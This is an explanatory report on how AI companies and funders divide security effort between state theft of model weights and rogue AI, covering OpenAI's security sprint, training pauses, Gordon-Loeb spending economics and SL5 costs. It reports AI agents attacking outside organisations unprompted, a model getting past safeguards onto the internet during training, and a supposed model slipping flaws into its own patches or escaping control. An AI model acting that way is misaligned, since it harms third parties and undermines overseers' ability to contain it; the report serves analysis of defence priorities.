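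Delay also distorts the comparison. The Google case took 22 months from arrest to conviction, while Hugging Face and OpenAI explained who was behind the July attack within weeks. A list drawn up in late 2026 will therefore include many of that summer's AI incidents but few of the state thefts from the same months. Even a complete list would give equal weight to a hacked test account and a stolen frontier model, although only the stolen model could plausibly lead to mass death.

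The cases are still good evidence that both threats exist. An employee stole AI secrets for China, and AI agents attacked outside organisations without being instructed to. Before 2026, someone deciding where to put security staff could have dismissed the second threat as speculation.

### Warnings from employees

OpenAI's staff had warned about both threats. Before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees told its leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. Five people familiar with the matter described these warnings to Reuters. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could also read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

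In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after that year's intrusion.

Later warnings were about the models themselves. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees wrote to top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the executives added no new precautions. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than recollections alone.

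Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems. The three were worried about outside attackers, but a sandbox also keeps a model away from other people's computers, so reviewing it would have helped guard against both spies and rogue AI.

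OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster. These reports also reflect some hindsight, because after an incident journalists look for people who predicted it, not for employees whose fears came to nothing.

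Outside researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. After Hacktron's intrusion, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's conversations on a compromised device. Its report sat neglected until one of the researchers directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

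An Anthropic developer resigned in September 2026, saying publicly that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. In early October, Cathedral reported that it had accessed Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

### OpenAI's security sprint

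One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve security infrastructure. OpenAI has described a similar but less permanent shift, saying that 25% of its product engineers took part in its last security sprint, a short, intensive push to find and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

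The two accounts probably describe the same event, but they imply different amounts of work. A reassigned engineer has a new job, at least for a while, whereas TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* says OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside "some time", which could mean a few afternoons.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint with more than 250 people from the company's security, research and product teams. OpenAI called it a "code red" and gave it priority over everything except critical business operations. If this was the August sprint, the quarter of product engineers who took part probably numbered fewer than 250, because the total also includes security staff and researchers.

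Even so, 250 is about twice the number of people Chaver found working on her priority problems worldwide, though the 250 may have done less work in total. OpenAI does not say how long the sprint lasted or how much of their time people spent on it. If all 250 had worked on it full-time for four weeks, they would have done about 19 person-years of work, a third to a half of what Chaver's 40 to 60 full-time equivalents do in a year.

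Most of this work also falls outside Chaver's priority problems. The participants found and fixed flaws in OpenAI's existing systems, closing 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI said it was concerned about outsiders using freely available models to run large numbers of AI agents against a company. Brockman similarly wrote that the Hugging Face attack gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker would soon be able to do.

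An attack by AI systems led OpenAI to move engineers mainly to defence against human attackers. This makes sense because a flaw that one company's agents can exploit is also open to a criminal or a foreign state with similar agents. Fixing such flaws also helps against rogue AI, because it leaves an AI system inside OpenAI with fewer of them to exploit. But it doesn't help the company detect whether a model in training is misbehaving.

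OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to write all the patches, and people reviewed the consequential ones. This lets a few engineers repair much more than they could by hand, so headcounts will become a less reliable measure of security work. It also means that an AI system helps build the defences meant to contain AI systems. If a model deliberately introduced a flaw, human reviewers would have to spot it among many legitimate changes.

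OpenAI presents the sprint as the beginning of a permanent, largely automated operation, but does not say how many of the 250 people stayed with it. On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint with researchers from Cathedral, the company that had recently broken into Anthropic. The announcement came after Reuters had asked OpenAI to comment on its employees' warnings, and it gave no starting date. The need for a second sprint suggests that many of the engineers had returned to their products, though some may have stayed in security.

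OpenAI also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reporting critical flaws. Four times Hacktron's payment would be $26,000. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that an unpublished software flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders.

Anthropic's clearest shift of effort was also towards general security, when it postponed its research on isolated networks. Companies have hired counter-intelligence officers in response to the threat of human spies, but as far as outsiders can tell, on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's sprint.

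### Pauses in training and testing

OpenAI dealt with the danger from its own models mostly by stopping or slowing work. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused certain tasks in which advanced models could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 7 August it paused internal work on its Astra model until stricter security controls were in place. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

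The pauses changed researchers' work but not their job titles. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements before they could proceed. A researcher who wanted to train a model in August may therefore have spent weeks on containing it. This could have shifted more labour towards work on rogue AI than any hiring programme, but it would not appear in a headcount like Chaver's.

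OpenAI estimates that the stronger monitoring continually needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Profile. This computing power is directed at AI systems, since the monitoring checks for attempts by the models to gain unauthorised access, steal data, cause damage or get around safeguards.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, its new safeguards failed to keep its latest model off the internet. The company then paused training of its most advanced models and later said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns.

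Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, had argued in July that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. The September failure happened during a training run, so staff who examine a model only before its public release would have been too late to prevent it.

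## What companies gain from security and who else pays for it

OpenAI lost research time in a race with other companies because of its pauses in the summer of 2026. Every frontier AI company makes this kind of trade-off, because the engineers and computers it assigns to security could be building products instead. Economists' standard method for working out how much protection is worth buying shows how a company can spend sensibly for its owners and still spend far too little on dangers that fall mostly on other people.

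### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The amount depends on the probability v of a breach if the company spends nothing extra, the loss L from a breach, and how quickly extra spending z lowers the probability. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes a breach impossible.

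A company should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) have managers apply this rule by asking whether spending another $1 million to protect a particular set of files would reduce the company's expected losses by more than $1 million.

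Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A company with an even chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $50 million, so it should spend at most about $18 million. Mathematicians later extended the proof to many more formulas, but others found cases where the limit fails.

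This calculation includes only the company's own losses. A breach can also hurt customers, other companies and the public, and economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include these outside losses. The best amount of security spending for society is then higher than the best amount for the company, so the company needs some further incentive to spend that much. The White House Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead companies to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity.

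### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and all sums are in millions of dollars. Suppose a frontier AI company faces two threats, the theft of a model and a rogue deployment. Each has a 50% chance of happening if the company spends nothing extra, so v = 0.5. Spending lowers the chance according to one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas:

Probability of a breach = v ÷ (αz + 1)

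α measures how much protection each dollar buys. With α = 0.02, the first $50 halves the probability from 50% to 25%, but the next $50 lowers it only to about 17%.

The company wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, z + vL ÷ (αz + 1). Calculus gives the point at which another dollar stops paying for itself:

z = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α

If theft would cost the company 2,000, then αvL is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the best amount for the company is 3.47 ÷ 0.02, or about 174. If a rogue deployment would cost the company only 300, the best amount is about 37. If either event would cost society 10,000, including the company's share, the best amount for society is 450 in both cases.

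| | Theft | Rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own loss | 2,000 | 300 |
| Best spending for the company | 174 | 37 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 11% | 29% |
| Society's total loss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Best spending for society | 450 | 450 |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 5% | 5% |
| Loss to society prevented by the company's last dollar | $5 | $33 |

The company spends less than half of what society needs it to spend against theft, and about a twelfth of what society needs it to spend against rogue deployments. This can happen even if nobody at the company is careless, because the last dollar it spends against rogue deployments prevents $33 of losses to society, only $1 of which is the company's own.

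### How large the company's own losses are

Whether a real company would spend more against theft than against rogue deployments depends on how much it would lose from each, and its losses from theft depend on the thief. A rival that copies an AI model and sells a cheaper service takes customers away, but an intelligence service that secretly uses the AI to design weapons does not, and the company may never find out. The company's loss from the most dangerous kind of state theft could therefore be closer to 300 than to 2,000. The spending model thus predicts heavy spending against attackers who would cost the company a lot of money, whether or not they work for a state.

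The gap between private and public losses widens over time because, as Nevo pointed out, a stolen model loses its competitive value sooner than it loses its capacity for harm. In the example, once the company's own loss from the theft of an old model falls to 100, the best extra spending is zero. A company following the formula would stop paying for additional protection while the model was still dangerous.

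Companies probably have more to lose from a rogue deployment than they did before the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, state, local and federal officials, including the White House, scrutinised OpenAI, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI also held back training runs and a product release. If such consequences raised the company's loss in the example from 300 to 2,000, it would spend 174 against each threat. It would no longer favour defending against theft, but it would still spend less than half of what was best for society.

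Defences that work against both threats also narrow the difference. If everything the company bought against theft worked equally well against rogue deployments, the same spending of 174 would also cut the chance of a rogue deployment from 50% to 11%. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's machines come close to working equally well against both, but monitoring for unauthorised work on its own computers does not.

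### Catastrophes and determined attackers

Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss is smaller than some very large number, and they write that their model is not intended for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses. One reason is that they treat companies as risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. People facing ruin would usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

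The formula in the example also gives strange results at the extremes. If society's loss rises a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000 (a trillion dollars), the best extra spending rises only elevenfold, from 450 to 4,950. If the loss has no upper limit, as some people would argue for human extinction, there is no finite best amount. If the initial chance of a breach is 0.5% instead of 50%, the best extra spending against a loss of 10,000 drops from 450 to zero.

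Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an event that has never happened, such as a rogue deployment that kills a million people. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou say that even ordinary companies find it hard to estimate probabilities and the value of information, which limits the model, but they still prefer a rough systematic estimate to none. That is reasonable advice for a manufacturer protecting its customer database, but for catastrophic AI risk the estimate would depend mostly on which expert the company asked.

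A company's assets also limit what it can lose. If a company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose no more in a catastrophe that costs the world $5 trillion than in one that costs $50 billion. Its private incentive to prevent harm therefore stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

The threat is also fixed in the original model, whereas real attackers decide how hard to try. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who keeps trying as long as the gains exceed the costs. They find that the defender should then generally spend substantially more than under the Gordon-Loeb formula.

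In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 and has a 75% chance of success unless the defender improves the system. Under the one-sided formula, the defender should spend about 1.7. Under Ebel and Mitra's model of the attacker, the best amount is about 6.9, because at that point even a first attempt isn't worthwhile for the attacker.

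But suppose the prize is worth 100 to the attacker and everything else stays the same. By the same formulas, the defender would have to spend about 74 to make the attacker give up, more than seven times what the defender could lose. Spending less hardly helps, because the attacker simply tries more often, so the defender does best to spend nothing extra. A government could well value a frontier model more highly than its developer does, since military advantage doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The company would then have good commercial reasons to defend only against criminals, even though the public might gladly pay the 74 needed to deter a state.

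Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, also from the original paper, leads to a similar result even when the attacker doesn't adapt. It puts the probability of a breach at v raised to the power αz + 1. With the same α of 0.02, a company that could lose 300 should spend nothing extra if the chance of a breach already exceeds about 82%, because each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar. An executive who shared some RAND experts' pessimism about stopping the strongest states could likewise conclude that defending against those states would waste money.

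*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes another assumption by modeling attacks that arrive in bunches. That seems realistic for AI companies, since a technique that works against one may work against its competitors in the same week.

Rogue deployments raise a different problem, because a company has far more control over an AI system it trains than over a foreign intelligence service. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can make its information harder to reach but cannot reduce the threat itself, apart from special cases such as giving fewer employees access. With its own AI system, a company can reduce the threat by training the system differently, giving it fewer permissions or delaying its use. A budget for barriers and alarms leaves out these choices, some of which mainly take time.

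### What SL5 would cost

If Jeffrey's rough guess is right, SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, or $3 billion a year for a company that spends $9 billion. Under the 37% limit, that spending would be in the company's own interest only if its expected losses from breaches were at least $8.2 billion a year, about 90% of its budget. A company that puts the chance of a serious theft at 50% a year would need to expect each theft to cost it over $16 billion.

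Few executives are likely to believe that about a model they plan to replace within a year or two. Jeffrey reached much the same conclusion without the formula. He thought existing incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5. His informed guess was that most companies were then between SL2 and SL3.

A valuable secret may not be well protected either. Jeffrey says that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35, but that Chinese hackers reached the plans through contractors that had much less to lose than the government did.

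Some of the cost of SL5 is for unfinished research. Jeffrey understood from RAND's work that the necessary research and development might take five years, and he hoped this was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the gaps in weight security would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, but that companies could make some of the improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated.

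Buildings are the most urgent of these, because a data centre is harder to change later than software. Security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add afterwards, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. US companies building these centres increased their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. IAPS does not expect the new centres to withstand advanced state attackers. Each centre that opens without the features SL5 requires makes SL5 more expensive for whoever later pays for it.

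The standards that builders normally follow are little help against such attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from electronic equipment and can reveal what it is processing. It also warns that monitoring tools made for ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

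Engineers who want companies to adopt SL5 also have to limit the burden on researchers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. They argue that frontier AI developers need data centre rules that are written for their kind of work, easy to update and "productivity-optimised". If a standard made every experiment take twice as long, a company could lose more from slower progress than it spent on equipment, and its researchers would have a strong incentive to get around the rules.

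### Speed against security

People inside AI companies most readily mention lost time as a drawback of security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He thinks they value speed over security even against the greatest adversaries of the United States. The Indian Express also reports that some employees who raised security concerns came away believing managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

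OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and so invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, cybercriminals and states. It pointed to its recent actions as evidence that its security programme works.

These statements are compatible, because a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on security, more than almost any other business, and still refuse measures that would delay its next model. OpenAI gave no amount, so outsiders can't compare its spending with the cost of SL5 or with its spending on research. DePue was giving one former employee's opinion about a whole industry, but his explanation matches Jeffrey's. Jeffrey calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be safer if all companies spent heavily on security, but any company that does so alone falls behind.

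Delays can easily use up the amount a company would be willing to spend on security. In the earlier example, theft costs the company 2,000 and the best total to spend is 174. If a security measure costs 20 to buy and delays a product that earns 20 a day by a week, its full cost is 160, which leaves only 14 for other defences. Counting only the security team's invoices would miss most of that cost.

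Security slows a company down in several ways. Once staff detect an intrusion, they may have to shut down machines to contain it, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the lost computing time makes this decision harder. Access restrictions interfere with the open research culture that OpenAI and Anthropic maintain to attract employees and help them make discoveries. Restricting an AI agent also makes it less useful, and customers pay for agents partly because they can do so much. Chris Meserole (2026), in his congressional testimony *The AI Security Landscape*, describes an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and communicate with the outside world. An attacker could use that combination to steal the data, so for riskier uses he suggests never giving one agent all three abilities.

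Plans to go public could strengthen or weaken companies' incentive to invest in security. The Reuters report suggests that extra security might complicate the huge stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, presumably because investors want rapid growth. But a listed company has more to lose from a public breach, since its share price can fall the same day. Economists use such falls to estimate what breaches cost.

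OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to shelve a model are the best evidence against DePue's view, but OpenAI took those steps because its own AI systems misbehaved. No frontier AI company is publicly known to have held back a model for months because a foreign state might steal it. A company that has just had to explain a rogue deployment to the White House understands how the incident harmed it much more clearly than a company that hasn't noticed a spy taking its files.

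### Compliance budgets

Most security workers have employers whose legal obligations influence spending more than any forecast of catastrophe does. A former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency started an Australian AI security company because no grants were available. Customers would pay for help with privacy, regulation, reputation and risk management, but few wanted to hear about highly capable AI systems.

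The founder now sells a course for corporate security teams by advertising compliance and career prospects. The course also covers testing, long-term safety and attacks on AI systems, and many participants reportedly finish it alarmed about dangers they had not considered. This account comes from the founder, who profits from the course, and the participants chose to enroll, so it doesn't show how the profession as a whole would react. It is better evidence of what employers will pay for, because the founder had a strong reason to find that out.

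Employers also approve the training budgets. According to the founder, cybersecurity professionals don't reject the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, but their jobs require them to prevent compliance breaches, ransomware and embarrassing leaks. A bank's security engineer may spend a week learning how to keep customer data out of a chatbot because a regulator might ask about it, but she would have to study rogue deployments in her own time.

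Other dangerous industries have used rules to make companies spend more on security. RAND studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where federal agencies and industry groups enforce common security standards. These bodies set up the regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The regimes combine rewards and penalties to change what is profitable for a company.

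In the Gordon-Loeb example, a penalty of 9,700 for every rogue deployment would raise the company's own loss from 300 to 10,000 and its best spending on security from 37 to 450. If the authorities discovered only half of the cases, the penalty would have to be about twice as large to have the same effect. A penalty would not work for a catastrophe that destroyed the company or left nobody able to collect it.

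Regulations create demand only for the security work they require. California's SB 53 doesn't require a particular level of security, so it gives companies little reason to pay for SL5. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must assign someone to the risk of a model copying itself out of their systems, but they need to plan for state attackers only if they expect them. The code therefore creates more reliable demand for work on rogue AI than for defenses against states.

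### Where the money comes from

Many of the largest spenders on AI security do not publish how much they spend on each threat. A dash in this table means that the documents describing a funder's work do not give an amount.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies' own budgets | – | Ongoing | Human attackers, and increasingly their own AI systems |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | More than $10 million | 2023 to June 2026 | Large-scale risks, especially AI's cyber capabilities |
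| CAISI, part of the US government | $15 million operating budget | After July 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, tested across several fields |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency | – | Ongoing | AI's cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI's resilience fund | – | Expected by Chaver | AI's cyber capabilities |
| Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | – | Open to applicants when Chaver wrote | Human attackers and rogue AI |
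| Investors in start-ups such as Irregular | – | Ongoing | Whatever AI companies and governments will pay to test or protect |

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole, its executive director, told a House subcommittee that the group had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. Split evenly, that is roughly $600,000 per member per year, a trivial sum for companies of this size. This figure covers only research paid for through the shared fund and excludes what the companies spend on their own security.

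The model predicts that companies will underfund shared research because it has large benefits for outsiders. A company that pays for a better test of whether AI agents can break into networks gets only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors can use the test without paying. The Forum partly solves this problem by having its members support the work together.

The US government spends more on CAISI each year than the Forum has announced in three years, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers it far too little. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it by the White House's AI Action Plan, more than five times its $15 million operating budget. IFP compares the $84 million to the price of one F-35A fighter. Top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn $1 million a year, and at that salary CAISI's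 current budget would pay for 15 people, with nothing left for other expenses.

Neither sum goes entirely to stopping state attackers or rogue AI. CAISI tests whether models can help with biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the Forum's money covers both security research and evaluations. Money spent on testing whether a model could hack a power station does not go toward stopping a spy from copying the model.

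Salaries give a rough idea of how little is spent on the priority problems in Chaver's count. Reuters reported that counter-intelligence jobs at AI companies typically pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At that rate, her 40 to 60 full-time posts would cost between $8 million and $30 million a year, and the two to ten that work on rogue AI, by the earlier estimate, would cost between $400,000 and $5 million. These figures leave out computing and buildings, and some of the people work for charities that pay much less. The annual wage bill for all the work on rogue AI in her count could be smaller than the pay of one security chief at a large company.

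### Which threats have a paying customer

Protection against ordinary criminals is the easiest kind of security to sell, because ransomware and stolen customer records cost businesses money directly. Companies of every kind buy it without help from philanthropy. Frontier AI companies also have strong reasons to stop corporate spies, and some of the defences they buy for this work against less determined state operations.

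Protection against AI's cyber capabilities has customers too. Hospitals and power companies want to keep attackers with AI tools out of their systems, and governments want that too. Chaver finds that this work has the most mainstream awareness and resources. Many of the possible attackers are states. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents in their operations. But hardly any of the money spent on defending against AI-assisted hackers helps keep model weights away from those states.

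Defending against the top operations of the strongest states costs more than customers want to pay. Chaver writes that there can be a large gap between market demand and SL5. She likes the idea of start-ups working on her priority problems, because they have to persuade customers to adopt what they build. But she recommends them mainly where a partial improvement is worth buying on its own and makes the eventual solution cheaper or better. A start-up that waited for customers to demand full SL5 could run out of money first.

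Irregular can sell AI companies tests that show how a state might get in, but they are less likely to pay to redesign their data centres in response. The public investment that Gekker and colleagues recommend would help fund such redesigns.

For now, a US non-profit is organising much of the planning for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project, which has more than 50 participants from AI companies, chipmakers, data centre operators and national security. The companies contribute people who know what would work in practice. Lending an expert for a few meetings costs far less than building what the group designs, so the companies' participation is only weak evidence that they would pay to build it.

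A company can end up paying to build a product that started at a policy institute. Chaver gives the example of location verification, which lets someone check where an AI chip is. IAPS, the institute, paid for the early thinking and promoted the idea, the government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia later paid its engineers to build the feature. This route worked for a feature that a chipmaker could add to its own products, but isolating a whole research company from the internet would be much harder to pass on to a supplier.

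When Chaver wrote, work on rogue AI depended almost entirely on philanthropy, and she expected hardly anyone outside the AI safety community to take it up. Her employer, Coefficient Giving, offered money for people changing careers and for new organisations. She invited readers to apply, so her description of the gap also promoted her employer's grants. A change in this funder's priorities could affect much of the small field at once.

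Frontier AI companies have since started buying some of this work. The computing power for OpenAI's stronger monitoring is a continuing expense. Donors could hardly replace that spending, because the computers, logs and models belong to the company. A foundation can pay a researcher to design a better monitor, but OpenAI has to decide whether to run it and how much of a slowdown in its own work to accept.

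## Arguments over where the next security worker should go

An engineer who could take any job in AI security has to choose which attacker to work against. The people who argue about this choice mostly want to prevent the same catastrophes, but they disagree about which attacker is more likely to cause one and how much one more person could do to stop it.

### The case for putting state attackers first

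People who would prioritize defending against states begin by arguing that a thief can easily train a stolen model to stop refusing requests. Jeffrey reported that his research group did this to Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download, for a few hundred dollars. He added that Llama 2 was not very capable, so the experiment showed that removing safeguards was cheap but not how much harm would follow.

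One objection is that states don't need to steal capabilities they can get from openly published models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects these models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Stealing a model would then give a state only the capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks, and only until open models catch up. This makes the theft of an ordinary model much less alarming. The theft of one of the newest models is still more worrying, because if its extra capabilities include help with designing a pathogen, a few months could be enough time to use that help.

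A theft could also speed up the AI race. Jeffrey expects groups willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than its developer would be. Most plans for getting useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts depend on using it slowly and cautiously, and a thief under pressure may not do that.

A scenario from an online debate uses invented numbers to show how model theft could reduce the time available for safety work. A leading country has a model that can do most AI research, and expects to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in about eight months at full speed. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the model. On a cautious estimate, the rival could now reach superintelligence in five months, so the leader is afraid to slow down. Without the theft, the rival would have needed at least another 12 months to build a comparable model, giving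 the leader 17 months for safety research and negotiation instead of five.

But better security could also make countries race harder. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Peter Jordan considers the two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, whereas if theft were impossible, the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others.

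The objection has some merit, but companies already train models for commercial reasons despite the risk of theft. Security will also probably improve eventually, whatever anyone does now. If a state steals a model that speeds up research and the developer's government locks down the company only afterwards, the result is both a theft and a race, whereas earlier security would at least have preserved the lead.

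The value of that lead depends on its length. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose models. If rivals can build an equivalent model within months, even perfect security gives a careful developer only those months. It could still reduce the number of groups that have the model, and with it the chance that somebody uses it recklessly.

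### When stealing weights pays

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee lists possible motives for theft and finds several of them weak, which makes the post a useful check on the case for prioritizing state attackers. It is a sketch that he dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. The last column of this table adds the likely attacker and outcome.

| Motive | Does theft pay, in Banerjee's view? | Attacker and possible outcome |
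|---|---|---|
| Selling public access to the model | Rarely, because the developer can run it more cheaply | State or criminal; lost revenue |
| Learning how the developer trains models | Not much, because weights reveal the design and little else | State or competitor; lost technical lead |
| Removing the safeguards | Yes, for surveillance, weapons or bioterrorism | State or terrorist; mass death |
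| Selling the weights to other states | Perhaps for over $100 million, though he is doubtful | State or criminal; more holders of the model |
| Using an unreleased model for AI research | Yes, if it speeds research up considerably | State; a faster race and loss of control |
| Publishing the weights on principle | Unlikely for a state, because of the diplomatic cost | Activist; misuse by anyone |
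| Escaping the developer's control | Yes, for a model with goals of its own | The AI system; loss of control |

Banerjee's example of a worthwhile theft is an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country 24 months behind could then catch up in about five months, if researchers were its only constraint. In practice it would also need a great deal of computing power, which Banerjee thinks some states, such as Russia, lack. This suggests that only a few states could use the stolen model to catch up. Misuse needs far less computing power, since a group can get instructions for a weapon by running the model briefly.

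Stolen weights generally don't reveal how a developer trains its models, but if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief may be able to extract trade secrets by asking the model about them. Banerjee adds that anyone who reached the weights has probably already taken much of the know-how.

His list supports prioritising defence against states for a narrow set of models, mainly unreleased ones that speed up research or could help with weapons. A worker who guards last year's chatbot does much less to prevent a catastrophe. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because companies would tighten security afterwards, although he would not be surprised if there were many chances. A patient intelligence service could save its best method of access for a more valuable model, so several years without a known theft would be poor evidence that the defences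 work.

### Can anyone keep the strongest states out?

If nothing can stop the strongest states, a worker who tries is wasting her time, however bad a theft would be. Some of RAND's experts held this view. Brundage half-jokingly calls such people "security doomers" but presents their case fairly. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Iran took very serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

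AI companies can't require security clearances the way secret government projects do, because many of their essential researchers are foreign citizens. No company would accept a measure that slowed research by half or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

In reply, Brundage proposes giving up on protecting most research ideas and concentrating on the weights. An idea can fit in a sentence or two, while a trillion-parameter model's weights fill a few terabytes. Almost nobody needs to handle the weights directly, since even the company's own researchers can question and retrain a model without copying it. A data centre could therefore allow the traffic needed for that work and cap the rate of all other traffic. At one gigabyte an hour, copying two terabytes would take nearly 12 weeks, and guards would have that long to notice.

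He adds that security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the organisations that hold the master keys for encrypted internet traffic routinely protect them, though a stolen key could be worth billions. Neither comparison is exact, because a nuclear weapon mostly sits in storage, as Brundage concedes, and a master key performs one narrow operation, while researchers want to run many kinds of experiments on a model.

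On cost, Brundage wants governments and companies to share the research. He prioritizes confidential computing, which was not ready for full-sized models when he wrote, and free, well-documented software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it. The aim is to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one.

That aim may be too modest in a race. A state two years behind might pay far more to steal the model than it would cost to build, because theft also saves time. Even so, Brundage's reply is enough to justify working on protecting weights, since a defence that fails against one or two governments could still keep out dozens of others.

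### The case for putting rogue AI first

The main argument for assigning the next security worker to rogue AI is that almost nobody works on it. Chaver counts between six and 20 people in the field, even though the behaviour or abilities of AI systems rank near the top in all three studies of expert opinion.

The count depends on which research is included. Chaver left out research on training models to behave well, which occupies many of the roughly 600 technical researchers in AI safety. Making models less inclined to go rogue reduces the same danger as catching them when they do, so the problem could have dozens of times more workers than her figures suggest.

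Chaver would probably answer that the two kinds of work matter in different futures. She thinks security is most important if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. Containment would then depend on the few people who had prepared for it.

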